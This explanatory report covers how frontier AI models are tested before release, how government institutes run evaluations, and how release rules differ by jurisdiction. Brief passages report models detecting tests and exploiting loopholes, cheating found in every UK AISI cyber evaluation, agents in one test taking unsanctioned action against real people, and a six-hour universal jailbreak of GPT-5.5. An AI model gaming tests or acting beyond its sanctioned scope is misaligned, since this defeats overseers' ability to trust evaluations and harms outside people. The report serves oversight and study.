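# Testing and Risk Assessment Standards for Frontier AI, and Whether Countries Can Share Them

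## What is tested before a frontier AI model is released, and by whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer tests whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards against such help work. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes that run their own tests, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. A few private organisations also test models, including METR, a research institute in Berkeley that checks whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help, and Apollo Research in London, which tests for deception.

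Definitions of frontier AI differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, define it as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, includes agents and robots that run on such models, and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Lawmakers have instead used thresholds based on the computation used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher. A computing threshold is only loosely tied to what a model can do, but it is easier to check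 than a capability threshold, which requires testing models just to find out which ones need further testing.

### One model and one attacker

A developer that has finished training a model may worry that it could help an attacker break into a hospital's network. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and within a week the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, according to a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

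An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Testing whether a model could hack a hospital, for example, involves several kinds of evaluation. A multiple-choice test on software flaws is the easiest to run, and a computer can grade it. An agentic evaluation gives the model tools and a replica of the hospital's network and records whether it gets in. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as attacking a system without being asked. In red-teaming, testers try to trick the model into giving help that it should refuse. A model can do well on one evaluation and poorly on another. It might answer every question about software flaws correctly but fail to get through the replica network,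 or get through the network but add little to what a skilled attacker could already do. The extra risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose is called *marginal risk*.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing time. If the model fails the hospital network test because the tester wrote a clumsy prompt or stopped the model early, the failure is not reassuring, because a real attacker will try again. A tester can also overestimate the model's ability by adjusting the prompt until the score rises, since the prompt may then suit only those particular questions.

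*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from doing harm or helping with it, such as trained refusals and misuse filters. A tester has to record whether they were on, because the hospital test measures the model's ability when they are off and the protection they provide when they are on. The same model can get a good result with safeguards on and an alarming one with them off. CEPA recounts that UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and that these were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Safeguards provide much less protection for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because whoever downloads the model can try to remove the safeguards.

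None of these results is yet a *risk assessment*. Risk is usually defined as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and a test score gives neither. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the missing steps. The first is to write a threat model, which sets out who would attack, by what route, and which part of the work a model could do for them. The second is to derive from it a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk of severe harm would rise significantly. The third is to design evaluations that show whether a model is getting close to that threshold, which they can do only if the elicitation was good enough. For the hospital, the threat model might be a criminal gang that can write a convincing email but cannot move through a network once inside, so the evaluation would test the model's ability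 to move through a network.

A *risk threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government requires a set response, such as stronger filters, a delay or no release at all. Developers mostly write their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that includes capability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A low score on the hospital network could therefore mean that the model is harmless, that the test is weak, or that the model behaved differently because it detected the test.

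### Four things called a standard

People who call for "common standards" for frontier AI may be asking for any of four things.

A technical test method is a set of instructions for running an evaluation so that someone else could repeat it and get a comparable score. The closest thing to an international one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Ten government bodies agreed on it in July 2026, and it draws heavily on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends scoring every model with the same criteria and graders, keeping the full logs, and giving the uncertainty along with the score. It also recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the test items and reporting results only from another part, typically 20 to 30% of the items.

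A management process sets out who in a company is responsible for each risk, when they must review it and who approves a release. The developers' own frameworks are mostly management processes. A company could follow its process fully and still release a model that could be used to hack a hospital, if it had set its own risk limit high enough.

Legal duties require a developer to test or report, and let a regulator act if the developer does not. As of early 2026, most risk management for frontier AI was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including the EU, had begun to require parts of it by law.

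Many people, though, are thinking of a threshold of acceptable risk, and governments that agree on test methods can still disagree about that threshold. Suppose two governments run the same intrusion test by the same protocol, and in both laboratories the model gets into the replica hospital in four attempts out of ten. Whether four is too many depends on how well each country's hospitals defend themselves, who is likely to attack them, what attackers can already download for free, and how much the government wants the model's benefits. The first three are facts that differ from country to country, and the last is a matter of values. The threshold can also change within one country. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects thresholds to change as society's infrastructure adapts to more capable AI, so a score that ought to stop a release this year might be tolerable once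 the hospitals have patched their systems.

The ten governments behind the shared method, working as the International Network, put the interpretation of results outside its scope. They also left out red-teaming, agentic evaluations and uplift studies, the tests that bear most directly on the hospital. A few months earlier, although they get on well with one another, the Network's members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question, along with what evaluators should publish and how to test whole systems rather than models alone. The hesitation is reasonable because many evaluations measure performance and have nothing to do with danger, but evaluators need a risk model to connect a score to a threshold.

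Rival countries differ more, starting with which harms they count. US debate focuses on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that covers concerns such as data leaks and false statements by models. The US government's testing centre concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

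A shared testing method is still useful, though it achieves less than the phrase "common standards" suggests. Two governments that trust the same test result at least know that they disagree about how much risk to tolerate, not about the model.

### The institutes and their network

Government testing of frontier models dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's closing statement published by the UK government, records an agreement between ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. China was not among the countries. The participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing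 role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, under their own laws. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where the models would be used. They also planned to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

Under that bargain, the home country tests a model and other countries receive the results, but the statement also preserves any government's right to protect its citizens from a model in use on its territory. These terms have been in tension ever since, because the participants left open how far a government should rely on someone else's test and when it should run its own.

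Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to have an evaluation process ready for the models due the following year. The United States set up its own inside NIST in the same month. The British institute has since examined more than 30 models and has early-access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA. In the same commentary, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, credits its success to early political backing, money, freedom to operate and good recruits. The piece argues for London as the place to test models, so its praise calls for some caution. Its main concession, that the institute cannot impose a decision on any company or government, is probably more useful.

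In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from issues such as bias to security risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime. The US made a bigger change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that its institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would continue to evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities. Its new mission is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" national security risks, and assess both American systems and those of adversaries. It must also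 guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, and CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In official American usage, "super intelligence" therefore covers ordinary commercial AI and does not imply that a system can outthink people.

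The institutes began to work together formally in November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was not on the Bletchley list, while Germany and Italy, which were, have no seats separate from the EU's. Members have run joint testing exercises and compared methods. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became co-ordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from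 name*, describe it as one of a series of such changes, although the Australian, Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

Members describe the network's purpose differently. British ministers talk about trust and adoption, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". So far this has not stopped the technical work. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met again in Seoul in July 2026, completed the document on automated evaluation, and plan to work on AI agents next.

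According to CEPA, China, Germany, Brazil and Israel have institutes outside the Network. In China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the World Internet Conference's report. India, which hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, announced its own institute in January 2025. However, a country can have an institute and still lack the ability to test. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries, and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

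### Three disputed questions

The first dispute is whether one country's institute can supply the reference standard, the documented method or benchmark that others check their own tests against. CEPA's commentator thinks London is the best place for an independent appraisal. Bradley, who helped build the institute there, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants an American-led forum.

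The Bletchley participants accepted assessment after deployment as well as before it, but it is more convenient to test a model at release than in the months afterwards. In those months, users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools, and attackers and defenders both learn. Continuous assessment would need somebody with lasting access to the model, a rule for when to test again, and some power to act on a bad result. It is not obvious what that power would be for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall it.

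The most political dispute is whether governments would apply a common standard evenly. CAISI is tasked with searching adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and malign influence, and with shielding American technology from foreign rules. Chinese authorities are building their own benchmark. Even under a common standard, a government could apply it strictly to rivals' models while giving its own developers the benefit of the doubt.

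## How does a government institute test a model?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, for anyone to download, by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, had a few days to test how well the model could attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, but that in one of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network without human help.

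The two institutes called the evaluation preliminary, and it was small, but it included most of the steps of a full government test. The British institute, UK AISI, had described those steps in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

### Agreeing access and choosing an attacker

The institute and the developer first have to agree on which version of the model the institute will get. UK AISI asks for both the version the public will use and a "helpful only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. It needs the second version because when a model refuses a task, testers cannot tell whether it could have done it. UK AISI also wants to switch the filters on and off and to train the model further. It asks to talk to the engineers who know the model best, and for a guarantee that the developer will not log the test, since a developer that kept the questions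 could train its next model on them.

OpenAI gave both institutes this kind of access to GPT-5.5 before its release in spring 2026. According to the system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, each institute received a near-final version and another that refused less often on cyber topics. The institutes had narrower access to Kimi K3 and could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off, while Kimi K3 kept its own. This difference could have made Kimi K3 look weaker than it was, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

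The institute next defines the threat model. To represent an inexperienced attacker, UK AISI recommends prompts that show inexperience, perhaps copied from real conversations between beginners and AI systems. In the main Kimi K3 test, the imagined attacker already has a foothold in a company's network and tells the model to take over the rest, so the test leaves out the break-in. The attacker's position is close to that of the criminal gang in the hospital example.

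UK AISI tries to write the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model. It calls this preregistration. The main reason is speed, because a release may be days away. Committing to a method in advance also gives testers less freedom to pick out the most striking result.

### From short tasks to a whole network

The easiest cyber tests to run are short puzzles called capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can check the answer, so an institute can run hundreds of attempts. UK AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Institutes often get tasks from outside organisations. In October 2026 the company Scale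 AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the American centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

For Kimi K3, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built on a real flaw in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model is told about the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

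Real attackers have to string many such steps together, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted in them. The one it used to test Kimi K3, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

An institute cannot run every test on every model. In 2024 UK AISI planned to begin with automated tests that take a few days and to go further only if the results were worrying or surprising. A standard test would add a week or two of manual work on prompts and some expert probing. The most intensive tests would take several weeks and could include studies with human volunteers. The Kimi K3 assessment was light by those timings. A false negative in the automated tests would mean that the better tests never happen, which UK AISI listed as an open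 problem.

### Eliciting ability, and containing it

After choosing its tasks, the institute turns to elicitation. Testers work on prompts and tools, and sometimes train the model on similar tasks. Recent models' results also depend heavily on how long testers let them work, which is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its harder short tasks and 100 million for each attempt at a network, and GPT-5.5 was still improving as it reached those limits. According to a summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. The finding that Kimi K3 reached step 17 therefore applies to a limit of 100 million tokens, and a patient attacker could allow it more.

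Good elicitation also makes the test itself more dangerous. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a routine cyber evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI reports 19 events, two of them involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI disclosed an incident during cyber testing in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". By October it had tightened the security of its test environment.

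Three American agencies responded to the same general problem with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies are NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure. They advise anyone who trains or tests highly capable agents to monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, shut down anything the agent should not be doing, and verify containment before restarting. They also want such incidents reported to them.

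### What ten attempts can establish

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks and scored 24%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress. It achieved the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Four closed models had already done so at least once, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

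One in ten does not mean that the model's true success rate is 10%. A run of good or bad luck could easily produce the same count from a different rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version fails with so few attempts: for one success in ten it runs from minus 9% to 29%, and a success rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

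(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With one success in ten, this comes to 0.211 ± 0.193, or roughly 2% to 40%.

UK AISI had tested several earlier models on the same network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, about the same as Kimi K3 in July. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card reports one success in ten attempts, but The Decoder, citing UK AISI's own publication, reports two.

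| Model | Complete takeovers of "The Last Ones" | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 (UK AISI's published figure) | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Most reliable model in the Kimi K3 comparison | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

Most of these intervals overlap a lot, but models with overlapping intervals can still differ, so it is better to compare two models directly. Fisher's exact test, a cautious method for small samples, gives the probability that two equally good models would produce results at least as uneven as those observed. With ten attempts each, that probability is about 2% for one success against seven, and about 6% for one against six, just above the conventional 5% threshold. For the probability to fall below 5%, the models generally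 have to differ by six successes, or by five if one of them never succeeds.

So ten attempts are enough to show that Kimi K3 completes this network less often than the most reliable model, but not less often than GPT-5.5 or the April version of Mythos Preview. They also do not establish that Mythos Preview improved between April and May, since two equally good models would produce a split as large as three against six more than a third of the time. Better evidence for that improvement comes from a second network, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed until the May version did so in three of ten attempts.

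More attempts would help, but a tester would need about 60 with each model to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is six billion tokens per model. Counting the steps completed in each attempt provides more information without requiring more attempts, since an attempt that stalls at step 25 is better evidence of ability than one that stalls at step 5. The comparison on ExploitBench is stronger because it rests on 41 tasks. The interval for no successes out of 41 ends at 9%, well below the 34% at which the interval for 20 out of 41 begins.

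For some purposes, though, one success is enough, because it shows that Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, and an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. OpenAI accounts for this by counting a simulated network as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 networks under that rule. A model with a 10% success rate would pass about four times out of five under OpenAI's rule but look weak in UK AISI's table of successes.

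The bigger uncertainty is how well the results apply to real networks, which none of the intervals account for. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists.

### One score from many tasks

The institutes also wanted to show how American and Chinese models had progressed over time, which meant combining different benchmarks into one score. They used an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version of such a model,

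log₁₀(odds of solving a task) = (ability − difficulty) / 400.

A model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving any given task, but its probability of success rises less than tenfold. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and another 400 points make them 10 to 1, a 91% chance of success. If it solves a harder task 1% of the time, the same gain raises its chance to about 9%. Testers can use the score to compare models, but not to identify the point where a model becomes dangerous.

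Kimi K3's score on this scale is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores come from more tasks in more areas of hacking, so the institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider interval. That may not be enough, because a model can be poor at attacking browser software and good at other kinds of hacking. UK AISI warned in 2024 that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking. The step counts from the simulated network give the score some support, as they also put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models.

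In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly state the statistical model behind a score. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, summarizes the argument. A score of 60% on a benchmark could mean that the model gets 60% of these particular questions right, or that it would get about 60% of all questions of the same kind right. NIST calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". People usually want to know the second, which is less certain because the evaluator might have happened to pick easy questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

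NIST's remedy is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, much as the 400-point scale does. NIST tried it on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simple averaging. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. They tended to get the same question consistently right or wrong when it was about tables of data, but their answers to the same question varied more when it was about logical fallacies. A tester would therefore learn more from repeating the questions about fallacies and from writing new ones about tables.

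The method requires extra assumptions about the data, though it offers some ways to check them. In the Kimi K3 case, NIST's distinction reveals a limit that the Wilson intervals don't show. The ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are all attempts at one question, so they provide evidence about Kimi K3's chances on that network, but not about how much those chances would change on another.

UK AISI's expert-level tasks have a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% of attempts (±15.9 points) and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (±12.9 points). The second range extends above 103%, which is impossible, like the negative success rate. Solving 19 of 21 tasks would give both the 90.5% and its margin, so the set probably had about 21 tasks. UK AISI later reported 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within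 the margin of error. In April it had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and comparing that figure with the 66.7% in the system card would have reversed the ranking.

### How much does the model help people?

All of these tests measure what a model does by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the more pressing worry is that a model's advice could enable someone to do work they couldn't do alone. Uplift studies test for this by randomly assigning volunteers to do a task with or without the model. The task must be harmless but similar enough to the dangerous one for the results to be informative.

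Such studies are slow, expensive and usually small. Suppose that 4 out of 20 volunteers succeed with internet search and 8 out of 20 succeed with the model. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the difference could still be due to chance. The comparison is also harder to interpret because volunteers differ in skill, some may use a different AI model on the side, and internet search now often includes AI answers. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The remedies they collected include standard libraries of tasks and keeping a record of test system versions, so that researchers can repeat earlier studies.

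Results also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a study in which novices attempted virus-related laboratory work, and the models did not help them as much as expected. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts with RAND, a research institute, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text cannot teach, was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about a model released today.

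Governments have no settled method for these studies yet. On 24 November 2026 the American centre, by then renamed CAISSI, published a first draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Trying to defeat the safeguards

For a closed model, the institute also tests the version that the public will use, including its safeguards. The testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI supplied UK AISI with a set of malicious cyber requests for GPT-5.5, and UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on all of them, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

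OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error. GPT-5.5 went on sale without a retest by the team that had broken its safeguards. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified, which is relevant evidence but does not replace that retest.

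A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. Testers should report how many hours they spent, because the strength of the evidence from a failed attempt depends on the effort behind it. A criminal group or a hostile state could easily put in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, automatically searching for universal jailbreaks in the later GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after release.

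Kimi K3 needed no such search, since it attempted the attacks when the institutes asked it to.

### Scoring and reporting

For open-ended questions, experts write a marking guide, a second AI model grades the answers, and the institute compares that model's grades with those of human experts. For long agent tasks, someone must also examine how the tested model reached its result, because UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

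The institute normally reports its findings to the developer first. UK AISI aims to do this before release, while there is still time to fix problems, and to give the developer enough detail to act on without revealing its full method. The amount made public varies. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card gives UK AISI's success rates, with margins of error for the short tasks. It describes CAISI's findings only in words, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for them. It says the model did better than earlier GPT models on two sets of cyber tasks, and that experts who probed it saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex.

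The Kimi K3 assessment was released directly to the public and listed the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit and the main weaknesses of the design. Neither institute declared the model safe or unsafe. UK AISI had written in 2024 that the science of testing was not mature enough for independent tests to serve as certificates.

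## What must be done before release in each jurisdiction?

In June 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all had an interest in two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. UK AISI tested both before their launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a peer's complaint in the House of Lords that the institute had found ways round the safeguards and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The EU's AI Act already applied to new models, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August. In the US, President Trump signed an order on 2 June with a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI, but on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models.

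The US government blocked a model even though it had disclaimed licensing, so the written American rules are a poor guide to what a developer will face there. The written rules matter more in other jurisdictions. The table compares the rules in force in December 2026 and New York's, which take effect in January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Who tests | Must testing precede release? | What becomes public | Who can stop a release |
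|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer and, under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | Yes under the Code, but no approval is needed | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US (federal) | Models that the NSA designates, using a classified cyber benchmark | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Voluntary on paper | Nothing so far, including the framework itself | Nobody under the June order; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
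| California | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer | Its risk report is due by release | The developer's framework and a summary of its risk assessments | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | The developer | Much as in California | Much as in California | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
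| UK | Whatever developers choose to submit | UK AISI, by agreement | No | Whatever UK AISI or the developer decides to publish | Nobody under a law specific to frontier AI |
| China | Public generative AI services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | The developer, with checks by regulators | Yes | A list of registered services | The internet regulator |
| South Korea | Models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | The developer | The duty covers the model's whole life, with no release deadline | No general duty; results go to the science ministry | The science ministry can order a company to end a breach |
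| Japan, Singapore, India | No binding category for frontier models | The developer, following guidance | Advised | Voluntary | Nobody under a general AI law |

### The European Union

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ mark, which may be long before training ends. Article 55 of the AI Act then requires the developer to evaluate and red-team the model, reduce any systemic risks and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. Article 55 sets no date for the testing, so the dates come from the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

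A company that follows the Code first writes a framework with capability thresholds and a planned response to each. It has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. It must then do a full risk assessment, with evaluations and a threat model, for each of four risks that the Code always covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

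The company compares the results with criteria it sets for acceptable risk, and releases the model only if the risk meets them with a safety margin. It sends the AI Office a full report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has supplied an interim version. The AI Office may therefore not see the full case for a model's safety until people are already using it. The Code requires evidence before release, but the company does not need permission.

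*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the original list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and find another way to prove that it does. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also expect more requests for information than signatories get.

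The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers as requesting information, requesting access to a model for evaluation, requiring measures against a risk, imposing fines, and asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Christoph's account, the Commission begins with documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It normally moves to restrict the model only after that, and it may first open a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Because the procedure has so many steps, it is better suited to recalling a model than to stopping one just before launch.

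Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same ceiling to withholding information or denying access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for these offences. A lower fine for withholding information would have tempted developers to hide a bad test result and pay the fine.

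It is unclear how much the AI Office will use these powers. It calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and expects to intensify them. Its unit for models with systemic risk is small, and Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but has not changed the powers over general-purpose models.

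### The United States

American testing began with voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the tests.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second route. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. NIST, which houses the government's testing centre, has only a consulting role. The order covers only cyber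 capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can fix their own systems. Public release can come later, although people often describe the access period as the 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

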